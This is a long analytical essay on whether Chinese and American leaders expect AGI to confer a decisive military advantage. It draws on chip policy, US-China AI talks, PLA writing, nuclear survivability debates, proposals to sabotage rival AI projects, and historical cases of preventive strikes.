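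Beijing is spending heavily on domestic chipmaking. Chan calls this effort "Manhattan Project-like", and it is the closest Chinese AI policy comes to a crash programme. Chinese chips took 41% of the country's AI chip market in 2025, whereas Nvidia alone held at least 90% before 2023. Chinese foundries aim to raise their production of advanced chips from 20,000 wafers a year to 100,000 within a year or two. A laboratory in Shenzhen has also built a prototype of the most advanced kind of chipmaking machine, though commercial use is probably years away.

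China would want its own chips for phones, cars and missiles in any case, and its semiconductor ambitions go back decades. Its chip programme is therefore not clear evidence of a quiet race to AGI, though someone who already believes in that race will see it as preparation. Chan dates the present urgency to two rounds of American export controls, the first against Huawei during Trump's first term and the second in 2022 and 2023. US officials designed the second round to slow Chinese AI, but they seem to have prompted the largest Chinese programme that could eventually speed it up.

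In 2025 Beijing also told its technology companies to stop buying from Nvidia. This immediately left Chinese laboratories with less computing power, in return for a stronger chip industry later. Like Trump's decision to sell the chips, it is hard to reconcile with a belief that AGI is both close and decisive. The evidence has since become less clear. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that by September 2026 looser American chip controls were one of Xi's top requests of Trump. Beijing may want the right to buy or refuse the chips, or its leaders may have become more worried about falling behind.

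The Chinese state gives AGI laboratories limited support. The national science ministry and Beijing's city government backed the creation of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence in 2018 and the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence in 2020. Zhu Songchun, who heads the second, also sits on the Party's national political advisory body. In 2023 he proposed that China treat AGI as today's "two bombs, one satellite", the Mao-era programme that developed nuclear weapons, missiles and a satellite.

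Zhu's proposal is the closest Chinese equivalent of the American commission's call for a Manhattan Project, and it came more than a year earlier. The outcome was similar, in that Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke found no sign in 2025 of major state investment in such a programme. Zhu runs an institute that would benefit from one, so his proposal is weak evidence even of what other advisers think. It does show that people near the top of the Chinese system have heard AGI compared to the atomic bomb.

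Chinese companies' release of open-weight models is harder to reconcile with the view that China is racing to build AGI. American laboratories can study these models and the American military can run them, and no government would publish the design of a weapon that it expected to be decisive. But the models are a few months behind America's best, so Beijing loses little by sharing them and gains influence in countries that can't afford American prices. Its attitude to open releases would be much more informative if a Chinese laboratory took the lead.

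In October 2026 the commerce ministry proposed export controls that would let it stop such a release. They cover 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access to them through websites or apps. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and new open-source exports would get simplified licensing. The ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable. According to ChinaTalk, companies have to register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect.

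China's government has begun to think some AI is too valuable to give away, or too dangerous, since the ministry also said it wanted to prevent misuse. The US government reached the same view about chips in 2022. But if the ministry expected one of these technologies to decide the balance of power, it would be unlikely to offer a simplified licence to publish it. The draft fits Stokes's finding that AGI is becoming a higher priority for the Chinese government, from a fairly low starting point.

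### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The most direct evidence of what China's leaders think about advanced AI comes from American officials who have discussed it with them. The first high-level talks on AI's dangers took place in November 2023, when Biden met Xi in Woodside, California. Xi and his foreign minister, Wang Yi, seemed serious about setting up a channel for emergencies. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that both men had "a conviction" at a conceptual level that the two countries needed to cooperate, but felt much less urgency than the Americans did.

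Chinese officials showed even less conviction. A large American delegation arrived in Geneva in May 2024 with high hopes, but four people who attended told the newspaper that the Chinese side dismissed concerns about runaway AI as academic and soon turned the conversation to export controls. Sullivan's explanation is that the Chinese "are not as AGI-pilled" as the Americans, so losing control of AI seemed abstract to them and hardly relevant to how China was using it.

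The Chinese delegation may instead have cared mostly about chips and brushed aside the Americans' concerns until it got something in return. Remler, who was in Geneva, suspects that Chinese ignorance of the risks is partly feigned, and the newspaper notes that Beijing had earlier won trade concessions by stressing how far behind it was. The newspaper also doesn't identify its four witnesses, who may all have been American. But Sullivan and Remler sat through much of the same diplomacy and disagree about China's motives, so it's hard to be very confident in either account.

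In Peru in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", as quoted by Sullivan (2026) in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*. The Los Angeles Times describes the accord more broadly, as keeping AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. An army could comply with the quoted wording and still use AI to detect launches, choose targets and advise the president. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, writing in the collection by Xiao and colleagues, considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic.

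The accord is weak evidence of what either government thinks about AGI. Two governments could sign it because they feared a software error in an early-warning system. Neither had to give anything up, since neither wanted to let a machine start a nuclear war. Sullivan valued it mainly as a first step, "a breaking of the seal". He urged Trump's incoming team to continue the talks, but found them not particularly interested.

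By the time Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the hacking abilities of the AI model Mythos had alarmed both governments, and officials had been quietly exploring how to revive the talks. The two leaders discussed AI and agreed to start an official dialogue. Sullivan thought China's "level of urgency" had gone up. The immediate cause was Mythos's ability to break into banks and government databases, which officials could fear without expecting AGI to win wars.

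The first session of the new dialogue took place in September as part of the regular trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Bessent had just met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. The two men already handled trade, so they may have been the most convenient people to hold the dialogue. Even so, neither government seems to have thought the subject required senior military officers. During Xi's visit to Washington later that week, the two sides agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, reports that they also agreed to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

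Standing beside Trump at the White House, Xi said the two countries had the ability and responsibility to ensure that AI "is always under human control". Trump had written that morning that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too. They took the same positions at their next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi again called for the two countries to prevent the risks of AI and keep it under human control, according to Xinhua's Russian-language report. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) describes the contrast between the two leaders in its headline.

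In Geneva, Chinese officials had treated loss of control as a theoretical matter, but two years later Xi raised it in public. Fear of losing control of AI often goes with an expectation that it will upset the balance of power, so this could be a sign that Xi's view of AGI has changed. But his words are weak evidence of that. Roytburg points out that they closely echoed speeches to the UN Security Council the day before, and that they let Beijing look responsible while it asked for chips. "Under human control" is also close to the language of the nuclear accord, so Xi may have meant no more by it than he did in Peru.

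The talks have produced little. On 10 November Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the two sides had held technical-level talks but had nothing to announce (IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026)). Bessent was more hopeful the same day, and expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to use the incident channel to warn each other. If either government thought the other was about to gain a decisive weapon, it would presumably want inspections and limits, but neither has publicly asked for them.

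### What Beijing thinks Washington is after

Chinese officials "naturally view any American diplomatic initiative involving limitations" on a technology "as being a trap", Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times. The suspicion isn't unreasonable, since it's easier to propose slowing down when you're ahead. The Americans who came to Geneva to discuss shared dangers worked for the government that had cut off China's access to the best chips nineteen months earlier, with the declared aim of keeping as large a lead as possible.

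Xiao Qian, who helps run the Tsinghua centre behind the 2026 collection, thinks the language of "winning the AI race" now dominates policy debate in Washington. She sees export controls, investment restrictions and technology alliances as parts of the same approach. She wants cooperation on safety, and warns that treating every advance as zero-sum makes it politically difficult just when it is most needed. She objects to containment, but never suggests that the United States is building a weapon to disarm China.

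China has organised other countries around a similar complaint. In July 2026 it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy, and promised to share AI more widely than American companies do. Pakistan, a founding member, told the Security Council in September that measures taken for safety must not become "instruments of denial of technology". Beijing publicly argues that American policy is meant to keep the benefits of AI for the United States. That argument reflects a fear about development and status more than about a first strike.

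Lu comes closer to describing an American bid for AGI. He argues that the United States follows a "model-centric path" with AGI as the ultimate goal, and that Washington began laying the groundwork in 2016 with a report from the Obama White House. But that report accepted experts' view that general AI was at least decades away. Lu also says the January 2025 order on AI infrastructure relied on Stargate, OpenAI's giant data-centre project, but Biden signed the order a week before Trump and the companies announced Stargate. Lu's other examples are the Genesis Mission and Trump's July 2025 orders, including one against "woke AI".

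Lu uses real documents to describe a ten-year American plan for AGI that continued smoothly under three presidents, even though two of them reversed many of each other's policies. Most of the documents concern research funding, data centres, exports or the politics of chatbots. The USCC did much the same to China in 2024, when it used a chapter on Chinese factories, chips and industrial plans to support a recommendation to race for AGI. Lu has no power to set policy, but a Chinese leader who got an account like his from an adviser would conclude that Washington had been pursuing AGI as a national goal for a decade, and might wonder why.

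## What does the Chinese military write about AGI and war?

Officers, engineers and professors connected with China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), have published thousands of articles about AI and war. Foreign researchers who have reviewed samples of this writing find that most of it treats AI as a better way to do familiar military jobs, such as finding targets or delivering supplies. AGI rarely comes up. But in January 2025 the PLA's newspaper published a full page on AGI that treated the idea more seriously than China's civilian plans do.

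### Intelligentized warfare

Chinese planners divide military modernisation into three stages. Mechanization means acquiring modern weapons, informatization means linking them through networks, and intelligentization means adding AI and related technologies. Xi Jinping told the Party Congress in 2017 to speed up intelligentization. In 2020 the Party set a goal of advancing all three together by 2027, as Stokes (2024) told the USCC in *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People's Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition*.

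Intelligentized warfare is the kind of war the PLA expects to fight. Iida Masafumi, a Japanese researcher who summarised the Chinese debate in 2020, found that writers in it expected commanders and AI to make decisions together. Unmanned weapons would do most of the fighting at the front, while people moved to the rear to plan. The battlefield would also extend to the minds of enemy leaders. How much this changed warfare would depend on how far AI developed.

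Stokes describes how the PLA hopes to use AI against the United States. American forces depend heavily on the satellites, data links and supply systems that connect them. China could break those links instead of destroying every ship and aircraft, but it would have to find the weak points during a battle faster than people can, which is what the PLA wants AI to do. This is a plan for winning a regional war against a stronger opponent, and it would leave American nuclear forces intact.

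The United States has strongly influenced Chinese military thinking about AI. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, a study from Lancaster University, traces Chinese writing on military AI back to 1988 but finds very little interest before 2015. In late 2014 the American defence secretary, Chuck Hagel, announced the "Third Offset", a strategy for keeping the American military lead through new technology. Chinese interest grew after this announcement and after AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. Chinese strategists concluded from the two events that the American lead was about to grow.

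They also saw a chance to catch up. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, formerly of the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA, called intelligentization a "rare opportunity" to overtake competitors on the curve. The metaphor implies that a leading country can fall behind when technology changes direction, which is almost the opposite of believing that the first country to reach AGI will stay ahead for good.

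### How official is it?

The goal is official, but the PLA has said little in public about how such a war would work. Bresnick (2024) wrote in *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a CSET study, that the PLA had released no official guidance on its concepts for intelligentized warfare and that its definitions were deliberately vague. Mayer (2025), in *Codifying intelligentized warfare*, argues that the 2020 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook from China's National Defense University, made intelligentized warfare the dominant model of future war. That is probably too strong, because Chai and Hsieh (2024), in *The Development and Challenges of China's Military Intelligentization*, wrote only that the PLA might change its guideline from winning "informatized" wars to winning "intelligentized" ones.

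Xi's speeches and the Party's goals are the best guide to what commanders have to prepare for, because an officer's career may depend on following them. But they set only a direction and don't specify how much AI will change war. A textbook shows what senior officers learn, though they needn't agree with it. Articles in *PLA Daily*, the military newspaper, go through political editing, so they show which views the military authorities consider acceptable, and those views can contradict each other. Academic journals show what engineers are working on, but the people who write for them may never have met a senior commander, and Bresnick doesn't claim that the writers in the study have any influence.

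Censorship affects all of these sources. Chinese authors risk their careers by criticising the PLA, so Bresnick treats a recommendation to improve something as a sign that the author thinks it is bad. *PLA Watch #1* (Morris and Gao, 2025), an Asia Society newsletter, reports that government measures in force since March 2025 further restrict the release of military information online. An author who wanted to argue that an American AGI could defeat China might have to do so in a classified journal. For foreign readers, what Chinese officers publish is therefore better evidence of their views than what they leave out.

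### The *PLA Daily* article on AGI

On 21 January 2025, *PLA Daily* published *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, by Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng (2025). Rong and Hu work at the National Defense University, which trains the PLA's most senior commanders. Hu has held the rank of major general, designed the PLA's first large computer war-gaming system, and received a military award under an order signed by Xi Jinping. An unnamed translator later posted an AI-assisted English version on the internet forum LessWrong.

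Rong and Hu avoid most of the ambiguity in the Chinese term for AGI by writing the term out once and then using the English letters "AGI". An editor's note defines AGI as human-level intelligence.

Rong and Hu think AGI would be more than an "enabling" technology, one that improves existing weapons without causing a military revolution. Their main reason is that AGI would speed up scientific and technological progress, which is also the starting premise of Aschenbrenner's case for a decisive advantage. They also expect AGI to make autonomous weapons so fast and numerous that attacking becomes easy and defending hard. People who see AI as only an enabling technology compare it to cyberwarfare, which delivered less than it promised.

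Next they ask whether AGI would end war by preventing miscalculation. They accept that it would make fewer mistakes than people do, but argue that its opacity would create an "artificial intelligence fog" and that good predictions might make leaders overconfident. They also argue that because AGI favours the attacker, the best defence would be to strike first, which would make war more likely. However, they are describing pre-emption between armies that already have AGI weapons, and never discuss attacking a laboratory to stop a rival from building AGI.

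They then consider whether AGI could be the "ultimate deterrent", as nuclear weapons are. They don't settle the question, but say the answer depends on who decides to fire. AGI would deter much less if people kept that authority, but machines that had it might start a war that nobody wants. Rong and Hu cite an American experiment in which language models launched nuclear attacks even when told to be neutral. They also warn that armies with no experience of AGI could easily overestimate what an enemy's AGI can do.

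Rong and Hu come closest to describing a decisive advantage when they ask whether AGI would change the nature of war. If the two sides were unequal, they write, the weaker one "may have no opportunity to act at all", and a simulation might settle a war before it began. AGI might also break a country's will to fight by controlling what its people believe. They conclude that the form of war may change but its essence will not, since war will still compel an enemy to submit, though it may not involve bloodshed. They also doubt that AGI will overturn the theory of war, because a machine cannot learn the practical side of war from books.

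The authors expect AGI weapons to spread easily, since they would be simpler to acquire than nuclear ones, and to start an arms race that includes small countries. A weapon that spreads like that cannot give one country lasting control. The authors don't say that the first country to build AGI would win, or that China must be first. They also give no date for AGI. An editor, Ye Chaoyang, writes in an afterword that people who think they have covered 90% of the journey to advanced AI often find they have barely passed 10%. The authors don't discuss whether AGI could find and destroy a country's nuclear forces.

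The article ends by advising the PLA to guard against an adversary's "AGI surprise strike". It shows that a respected general could tell a military audience in early 2025 that AGI would change war more than engines or computers had. But it was not a statement of policy, and many of its boldest ideas are phrased as questions.

### What others have written since

Some PLA-affiliated researchers are more optimistic than Rong and Hu. In a paper described by Morris and Gao, they say they think AI can strengthen deterrence by helping each side read the other's signals and decide faster. They also worry that AI weapons would reward whoever acts first, and they want arms control to cover these weapons. The paper is about AI in general, so it only partly addresses the argument in the article on AGI.

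The largest recent survey, RAND's *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop et al., 2026), reviewed more than 100 articles published from January 2024 to July 2025 in 16 journals and the military press. Most were about the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to destroying it. Engineers wrote about recognising radar jamming, tracking ships and steering drone swarms. *PLA Daily* printed one or two articles a month on AI in the kill chain, including one in which a major general promised "instant kills". The other main subject was logistics, including plans for automated warehouses and robots that could repair equipment in the field.

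Fu Wanjuan, a professor at the National University of Defense Technology, made the most ambitious statement in the survey, writing in August 2025 that China should create "a new generational gap with the armed forces of developed countries". Such a gap could decide a conventional war, but Fu expected it to come from adding AI, machine learning and cloud computing to existing forces, without any sudden arrival of AGI.

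Wang and colleagues found that PLA authors paid little attention to uncontrolled AI or the risk of escalation, though Rong and Hu discussed both during the same period. Wang and colleagues suggest that officers may lack interest, leave the subject to civilians, or write about it only in secret. Even with ordinary military AI, they found no evidence that by mid-2025 the PLA had put into practice its ideas for faster decisions or cooperating drones. In January 2026, however, Chinese state television reported that one operator could control more than 200 drones in tests.

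The translator of Rong and Hu's article saw no follow-up to it in 2025 or 2026. The titles of later articles fit that impression. For example, Yuan (2026) cites a 2026 article in the Chinese magazine *Military Digest* on how generative AI will "empower" future warfare, which sounds like the enabling view that Rong and Hu rejected. Events may be shifting the discussion again. Morris, Gao and Cheng (2026), in *PLA Watch #18*, noticed more PLA commentary this spring, but it was about how the United States had used AI in combat.

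The PLA's purchasing shows what it wants now better than essays do. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) examined thousands of purchasing requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. The requests concentrated on AI for command, communications, cyber operations, surveillance and targeting, much the same subjects that the journals cover. A secret AGI programme might not appear in published requests, but the overlap suggests that the journals give a fair picture of the PLA's everyday priorities.

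### Enthusiasm and distrust

The Lancaster study covers a longer period, from 1988 to 2022. The researchers searched CNKI, China's largest academic database, for every article with both "intelligent" and "military" in its title. They found 140, containing more than 800,000 Chinese characters. The authors were mainly officers, defence engineers, analysts and academics. The researchers read every article, then used software to count how often words appeared and which words stood next to "USA". This method measures what authors pay attention to better than what they believe, because an article that describes American AI as dangerous would add as much to the count as one that describes it as overrated.

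The researchers found a consensus that AI would profoundly affect future war. Some authors predicted wars in which machines kill people automatically. Li Hao and Du Yanbo, who were among the few sceptics, warned in 2022 that reforms based on a vague understanding of AI could bring "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder". Almost all the other authors wanted China to move faster.

Ninety of the 140 articles, or 64%, mentioned the United States, and they named it more often than all other countries combined. Chinese strategists admired American military AI and feared falling further behind it. They called China's own progress "relatively lagging", and some thought that Israel and Russia were also ahead in practical use. They wrote more about narrowing the gap than about overtaking the United States. At the same time, commissioners in Washington were warning that China might surge ahead.

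One of those strategists was Hu Xiaofeng, who later co-wrote the article on AGI. In 2016, soon after AlphaGo's victory, he compared three stages of military modernization. He wrote that a country that is late to mechanize can buy new equipment, and one that is late to informatize can catch up gradually, but one that is late to intelligentize may never catch up, because "war may not give you time to catch up". Of all the Chinese military writing in these studies, this comes closest to the belief that the leader keeps its lead. But his reason was that war might come before China caught up, and he was writing about AI in command systems rather than AGI. By 2025 he and Rong were stressing how easily AGI weapons would spread.

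Bresnick's study gives more space to doubts. It concentrates on 59 articles that discussed obstacles to using military AI, out of 130 Chinese articles on the subject from 2020 to 2022. PLA authors wrote 20 of the 59, defence-industry researchers 16, and academics at civilian universities 12. Most of the writers thought the United States was ahead. They complained that nobody could explain why an AI system had made a recommendation, and that an enemy could deceive it with false data. China has not fought a war for more than four decades, so it has little combat data for training AI. Researchers at a naval academy added that the PLA still keeps some of its records on paper.

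The two studies seem to disagree about how common caution is, partly because of how they chose their articles. The Lancaster study selected articles with "intelligent" and "military" in the title, which its researchers acknowledge enthusiasts are more likely to write, while Bresnick looked for complaints. The same author can also be both enthusiastic and cautious, and may list problems with AI and then ask for more money to solve them. A bigger limitation is that both samples end in 2022, before Chinese officers had much time to react to ChatGPT.

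Writers in the newer articles that Wang and colleagues reviewed still distrusted AI, worrying that it would invent facts and trap commanders in an "information cocoon". It is harder to tell how commanders themselves feel. Stokes thinks they may be reluctant to trust systems they can't control, or that Party leaders may trust machines more than they trust officers. The PLA has long complained that some of its officers cannot judge a situation or make decisions on their own, which gives it a practical reason to want AI even if AI never becomes decisive. Some outsiders suspect that the PLA hopes for too much from AI. Colonel Koichiro Takagi of Japan's army raised the question in a 2025 article, *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*

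### Could AI expose China's nuclear forces?

Fear of a disarming strike would be the most likely reason for a Chinese officer to think an American lead in AI could be decisive. China has far fewer nuclear weapons than the United States and has promised since 1964 never to use them first, so its deterrent depends on enough of them surviving an attack. Chinese strategists worry that AI could make it harder for those weapons to survive. Alex Richter, a student at Berkeley, collected their arguments in a 2025 article for the Jamestown Foundation.

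In 2021, analysts from the National University of Defense Technology wrote that AI-assisted hacking could "paralyze" nuclear systems so quickly that a country would feel pressure to fire while it still could. A *PLA Daily* article from the same year warned that drone swarms could slip through air defences and destroy missiles, command posts and warning radars, giving the attacker "unilaterally assured destruction". The phrase, a play on mutually assured destruction, almost exactly describes a decisive military advantage, but Richter's account of the article doesn't mention AGI.

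Submarines are supposed to be the safest part of a nuclear force, but China has only six that carry ballistic missiles, compared with 14 American ones. Some Chinese experts think cheap underwater drones could wait at the narrow passages submarines must use, then follow them out to sea. One Beijing researcher said in 2024 that the danger is greater for China because it has fewer submarines than other nuclear powers and they perform worse.

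Other Chinese experts disagree. They argue that drones with ordinary explosives cannot break hardened silos, that no country could build enough underwater drones to search the oceans, and that mobile missiles can hide in mountain caves beyond a drone's range. Two civilian scholars who share this view, Jia Zifang and Wang Dong, concluded in 2020 that AI would strengthen conventional deterrence without upsetting the nuclear balance. Liu Shengxiang and Li Zhihao, also civilians, argued in 2024 that AI would weaken nuclear deterrence because it is hard to trace and spreads easily. They thought this would create problems for every nuclear power, even the one with the best AI.

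Even before this debate, Chinese strategists worried that American missile defences and accurate conventional missiles threatened China's nuclear deterrent, and AI adds to that worry. According to CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?*, Chinese writers have become more concerned about the vulnerability of their nuclear forces, but still think China can keep its promise not to use nuclear weapons first if those forces can survive an attack and retaliate. Stokes thinks worries about AI could be one of several reasons for China's nuclear build-up.

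Chinese experts mostly propose military and technical solutions. They want more mobile missiles that are better at penetrating defences, and backup networks that are harder for an enemy to map. Strategists who recommend these measures evidently think China can still counter the threat, as Fearon expects a threatened state to do. If Chinese planners expected AGI to overcome all these measures, they would have less reason to pay for them, although they might still build them to gain time.

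China also seems to be preparing to retaliate sooner. *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (2026), from CGSR, a research centre at an American nuclear weapons laboratory, judges that China is probably adopting an "early warning counterstrike" posture, in which it could launch after detecting an attack but before the warheads landed. The 2020 *Science of Military Strategy* had already called for rapid response and land-based missiles on high alert, according to a Jamestown Foundation article. Missiles launched in time don't have to survive the strike, but leaders would have only minutes to decide whether a warning was real.

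Some Chinese experts want AI to help sort the warning data, while others fear that an enemy could deceive it. CGSR finds that China still appears to follow its no-first-use policy, but thinks China's leaders would probably consider abandoning the policy if they faced a threat to their existence. The strategists in Richter's survey name cyberattacks, drones and submarine tracking as dangers to China's deterrent, but none names an American AGI.

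## Would leaders who held the belief attack a rival's AI programme?

A leader who was sure that AGI would be decisive might still decide not to attack the rival closest to building it, because the attack could fail or start a nuclear war. The belief gives a leader a motive, but the leader also needs a plan with a reasonable chance of working. Most of the people who have published plans for such an attack have no power to carry them out.

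### Proposals to sabotage or strike

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang made the best-known proposal in *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025. They call it "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one state tries to dominate the others through AI, its rivals sabotage the project. They might begin by secretly spoiling training runs, the long computations that produce a model, and could go as far as bombing data centres. Because each state knows its rivals would do this, none tries for dominance.

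The three of them propose MAIM as a policy, but they also think it already describes the position of the AI superpowers. They predict that "states will act to disable threatening AI projects", as quoted in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a reply by Mazarr, a researcher at RAND. All three are outside government, although Schmidt once chaired a national commission on AI. Mazarr writes that neither side seems to be thinking this way so far. He says American officials assume that they are ahead and can stay there, while most reports on official thinking in China describe experts who expect a gradual contest and see no moment of profound disadvantage approaching.

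MAIM is also meant to stop a state that is about to lose control of its own AI. A government might therefore sabotage a foreign laboratory because it feared an accident, even if it did not believe that AGI would give the laboratory's owner a decisive advantage.

In an August 2026 report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Jacob Stokes advises the United States to run an exercise testing when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and to prepare to steal or reverse-engineer the technology if China gets it first. The report's summary doesn't specify what intervention would involve. According to a South China Morning Post article excerpted by ludditus in *Quick Luddite Notes*, Stokes wants Washington to prepare for extreme measures, including military strikes on Chinese data centres. The article adds that these could include preventive strikes before China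 had AGI. Stokes said the Pentagon and the National Security Agency should start working out what intelligence would justify such action, and consider which sites to hit, with what weapons, and whether the strikes might lead to a general war.

Stokes was a national security staffer in the Obama administration but is now at a think tank, so his advice doesn't show what the Trump administration is planning. It also doesn't show that he thinks AGI would be decisive. In his report, he assumes for the sake of argument that AGI is imminent or already exists, but still writes that it "would not automatically convert to geopolitical dominance". The state that had it would need to turn it into wealth and power, and might fail. He wants the government to think through an attack in advance, as governments do with many things they don't expect to happen.

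William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, told the newspaper that bombing data centres because of what they might do in future would be "the height of recklessness". There is a recent precedent for attacking data centres, as Iran bombed Amazon's in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, during its conflict with the United States. But Iran was already fighting, and neither the Emirates nor Bahrain has nuclear weapons.

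### What would hold a convinced leader back

The main deterrent to attacking a rival's AI programme is nuclear retaliation. AGI is supposed to remove that deterrent, but a preventive attack would have to come before the rival's programme succeeds, while both states can still destroy each other's cities. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either power going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless.

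Suppose a Chinese leader sees a 60% chance that the United States will gain a decisive lead and use it to subjugate China, and thinks an attack would reduce that to 40%. If nuclear war would be as bad as subjugation, the attack is worth making as long as its chance of causing nuclear war is below about 33%. If nuclear war would be twice as bad, the limit falls to 12.5%. If the attack would also reduce the danger only to 55%, the limit is about 3%. The leader is equally worried about American AGI in all three cases, so the decision depends mostly on how much the attack would reduce the danger.

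Mazarr doubts that an attack would do much. His essay repeats several objections to MAIM from Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. One is that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. This is a good argument against trying to destroy a whole industry, but a weaker one against trying to delay a single project by a few months, which might involve far fewer targets. Even then, copies of a model can survive in other buildings, and a delay helps only if the attacker can use the time.

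The attacker would also have to know when to strike. Mazarr sees no obvious threshold at which AI becomes dangerous enough to justify a war, and he doubts that spies could report a rival's progress reliably enough. Suppose there is a 5% chance in a given year that a rival is about to reach superintelligence. Suppose also that intelligence agencies would raise the alarm 80% of the time if it were, and 10% of the time if it weren't. An alarm would then have only about a 30% chance of being right, so a leader who struck at every alarm would usually be attacking a rival that wasn't about to reach superintelligence.

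Sabotage threats might also speed up the race they are supposed to stop. Mazarr points out that if superintelligence would let a state block an attack, each side would want to build it before the other noticed. Both sides would then have more reason to keep their work secret, and would watch each other with what he calls "an intensity verging on paranoia".

Some leaders may not take superintelligence seriously enough to consider attacking a rival's programme. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are likely to dismiss it as science fiction because they have no experience of it. This would make preventive war less likely, but it would also make it harder to get governments to guard against losing control of AI. The argument is probably weaker now that Mythos has alarmed officials in Washington and Beijing, although a model that can break into banks is still far from being able to disarm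 a nuclear power.

Karl Mueller suggests that a Chinese leader who takes AGI seriously might still prefer to be a fast follower. Beijing would then have reason to attack only if it expected that it couldn't copy the next advance in time. The United States would also be a fast follower if it took Stokes's advice to steal Chinese AGI, though he admits that it has been decades since American intelligence was organised to steal technology.

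Katzke and Futerman argue that if superintelligence really is decisive, these reasons for caution may not be enough. They think a state racing to build it would face a serious danger of war unless its rivals didn't understand what was at stake, didn't know about the project, or expected to win the race themselves. A rival that met none of these conditions might choose a limited attack, using hackers, conventional missiles or even small nuclear weapons, and hope that the victim would accept the damage rather than start an all-out nuclear war. They add that non-nuclear options may make an attack more likely, because they look less dangerous to the attacker.

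They assume, rather than try to prove, that states are rational and well informed. Their argument shows that someone who wants to race because superintelligence would be decisive should expect rivals to consider attacking, but not that Xi Jinping or Donald Trump holds that belief or would judge a limited attack easy to contain.

### What leaders did in the past

Before nuclear weapons, fear of a rival's growing power helped start wars. In 1914 Germany's chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, thought that within two or three years Russia would be too strong to beat, and he wanted to fight before then. Since 1945 leaders have often considered attacking foreign nuclear programmes, probably the closest parallel to an AI programme.

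The United States had the only atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 and knew this wouldn't last. Some Americans wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it caught up, and in 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, suggested in a speech starting a war to compel peace. Truman's administration disowned the speech. NSC 68, a secret policy paper that officials wrote for Truman that spring, had already rejected preventive war. The officials doubted that an atomic attack would make the Soviet Union surrender, and thought many Americans would find it repugnant. This case counts against Burdette and Demelash's finding that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly than to prevent one, although the American arsenal was still small and couldn't have guaranteed a quick victory.

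John F. Kennedy was so worried about a Chinese bomb that in 1963 he had his envoy, Averell Harriman, ask Nikita Khrushchev whether the Soviet Union would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action. Khrushchev wasn't interested. A State Department study the next year concluded that a small Chinese arsenal would do little to change the balance of power. In September 1964 Lyndon Johnson and his advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested its first bomb a month later. Officials had come to believe that a Chinese bomb would matter less than Kennedy had feared, and that belief made it easier to leave China alone.

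Israel's prime minister Menachem Begin believed that an Iraqi bomb would threaten his country's existence, and in 1981 he sent aircraft to destroy the Osirak reactor. Iraq then began a larger, secret programme. In 2007 Israel destroyed a reactor in Syria after George W. Bush had refused to. American intelligence agencies were confident that the building was a reactor, but much less confident that Syria had a nuclear weapons programme. Bush had invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons of mass destruction that it turned out not to have.

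In March 2025 Trump's director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, told Congress that the agencies did not think Iran was building a nuclear weapon. Trump said in June that he didn't care what she had said and that Iran was very close to having one. A few days later he ordered strikes on three Iranian nuclear sites. This is probably the most relevant case for judging what an American president might do about Chinese AI, because Trump is still president. It suggests he might act on his own view of a foreign programme even if his intelligence agencies disagreed. But Iran, unlike China, had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and Israel had already spent more than a week damaging its air defences.

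In all these cases, leaders attacked countries without nuclear weapons and left the strongest powers alone. The Soviet Union came close to breaking this pattern in 1969, when one of its diplomats asked an American official how the United States would react to an attack on China's nuclear sites, but it didn't attack. The pattern is reassuring for the United States and China today. Still, none of these leaders thought the rival's programme would soon make nuclear retaliation impossible, so the cases don't show how a leader who believed that would act. They are also weaker evidence about secret sabotage. Most accounts attribute Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iran's centrifuges, to the United States and Israel, and Iran did not go to war over it.

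Rendall and colleagues reply that a leader might risk nuclear war anyway, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, to keep a rival from gaining a decisive strategic advantage. They think this would be especially likely if a rival's leading AI systems were clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion. The crisis does show that leaders will run terrible risks. Kennedy later put the chance of war at between one in three and even, according to his aide Theodore Sorensen.

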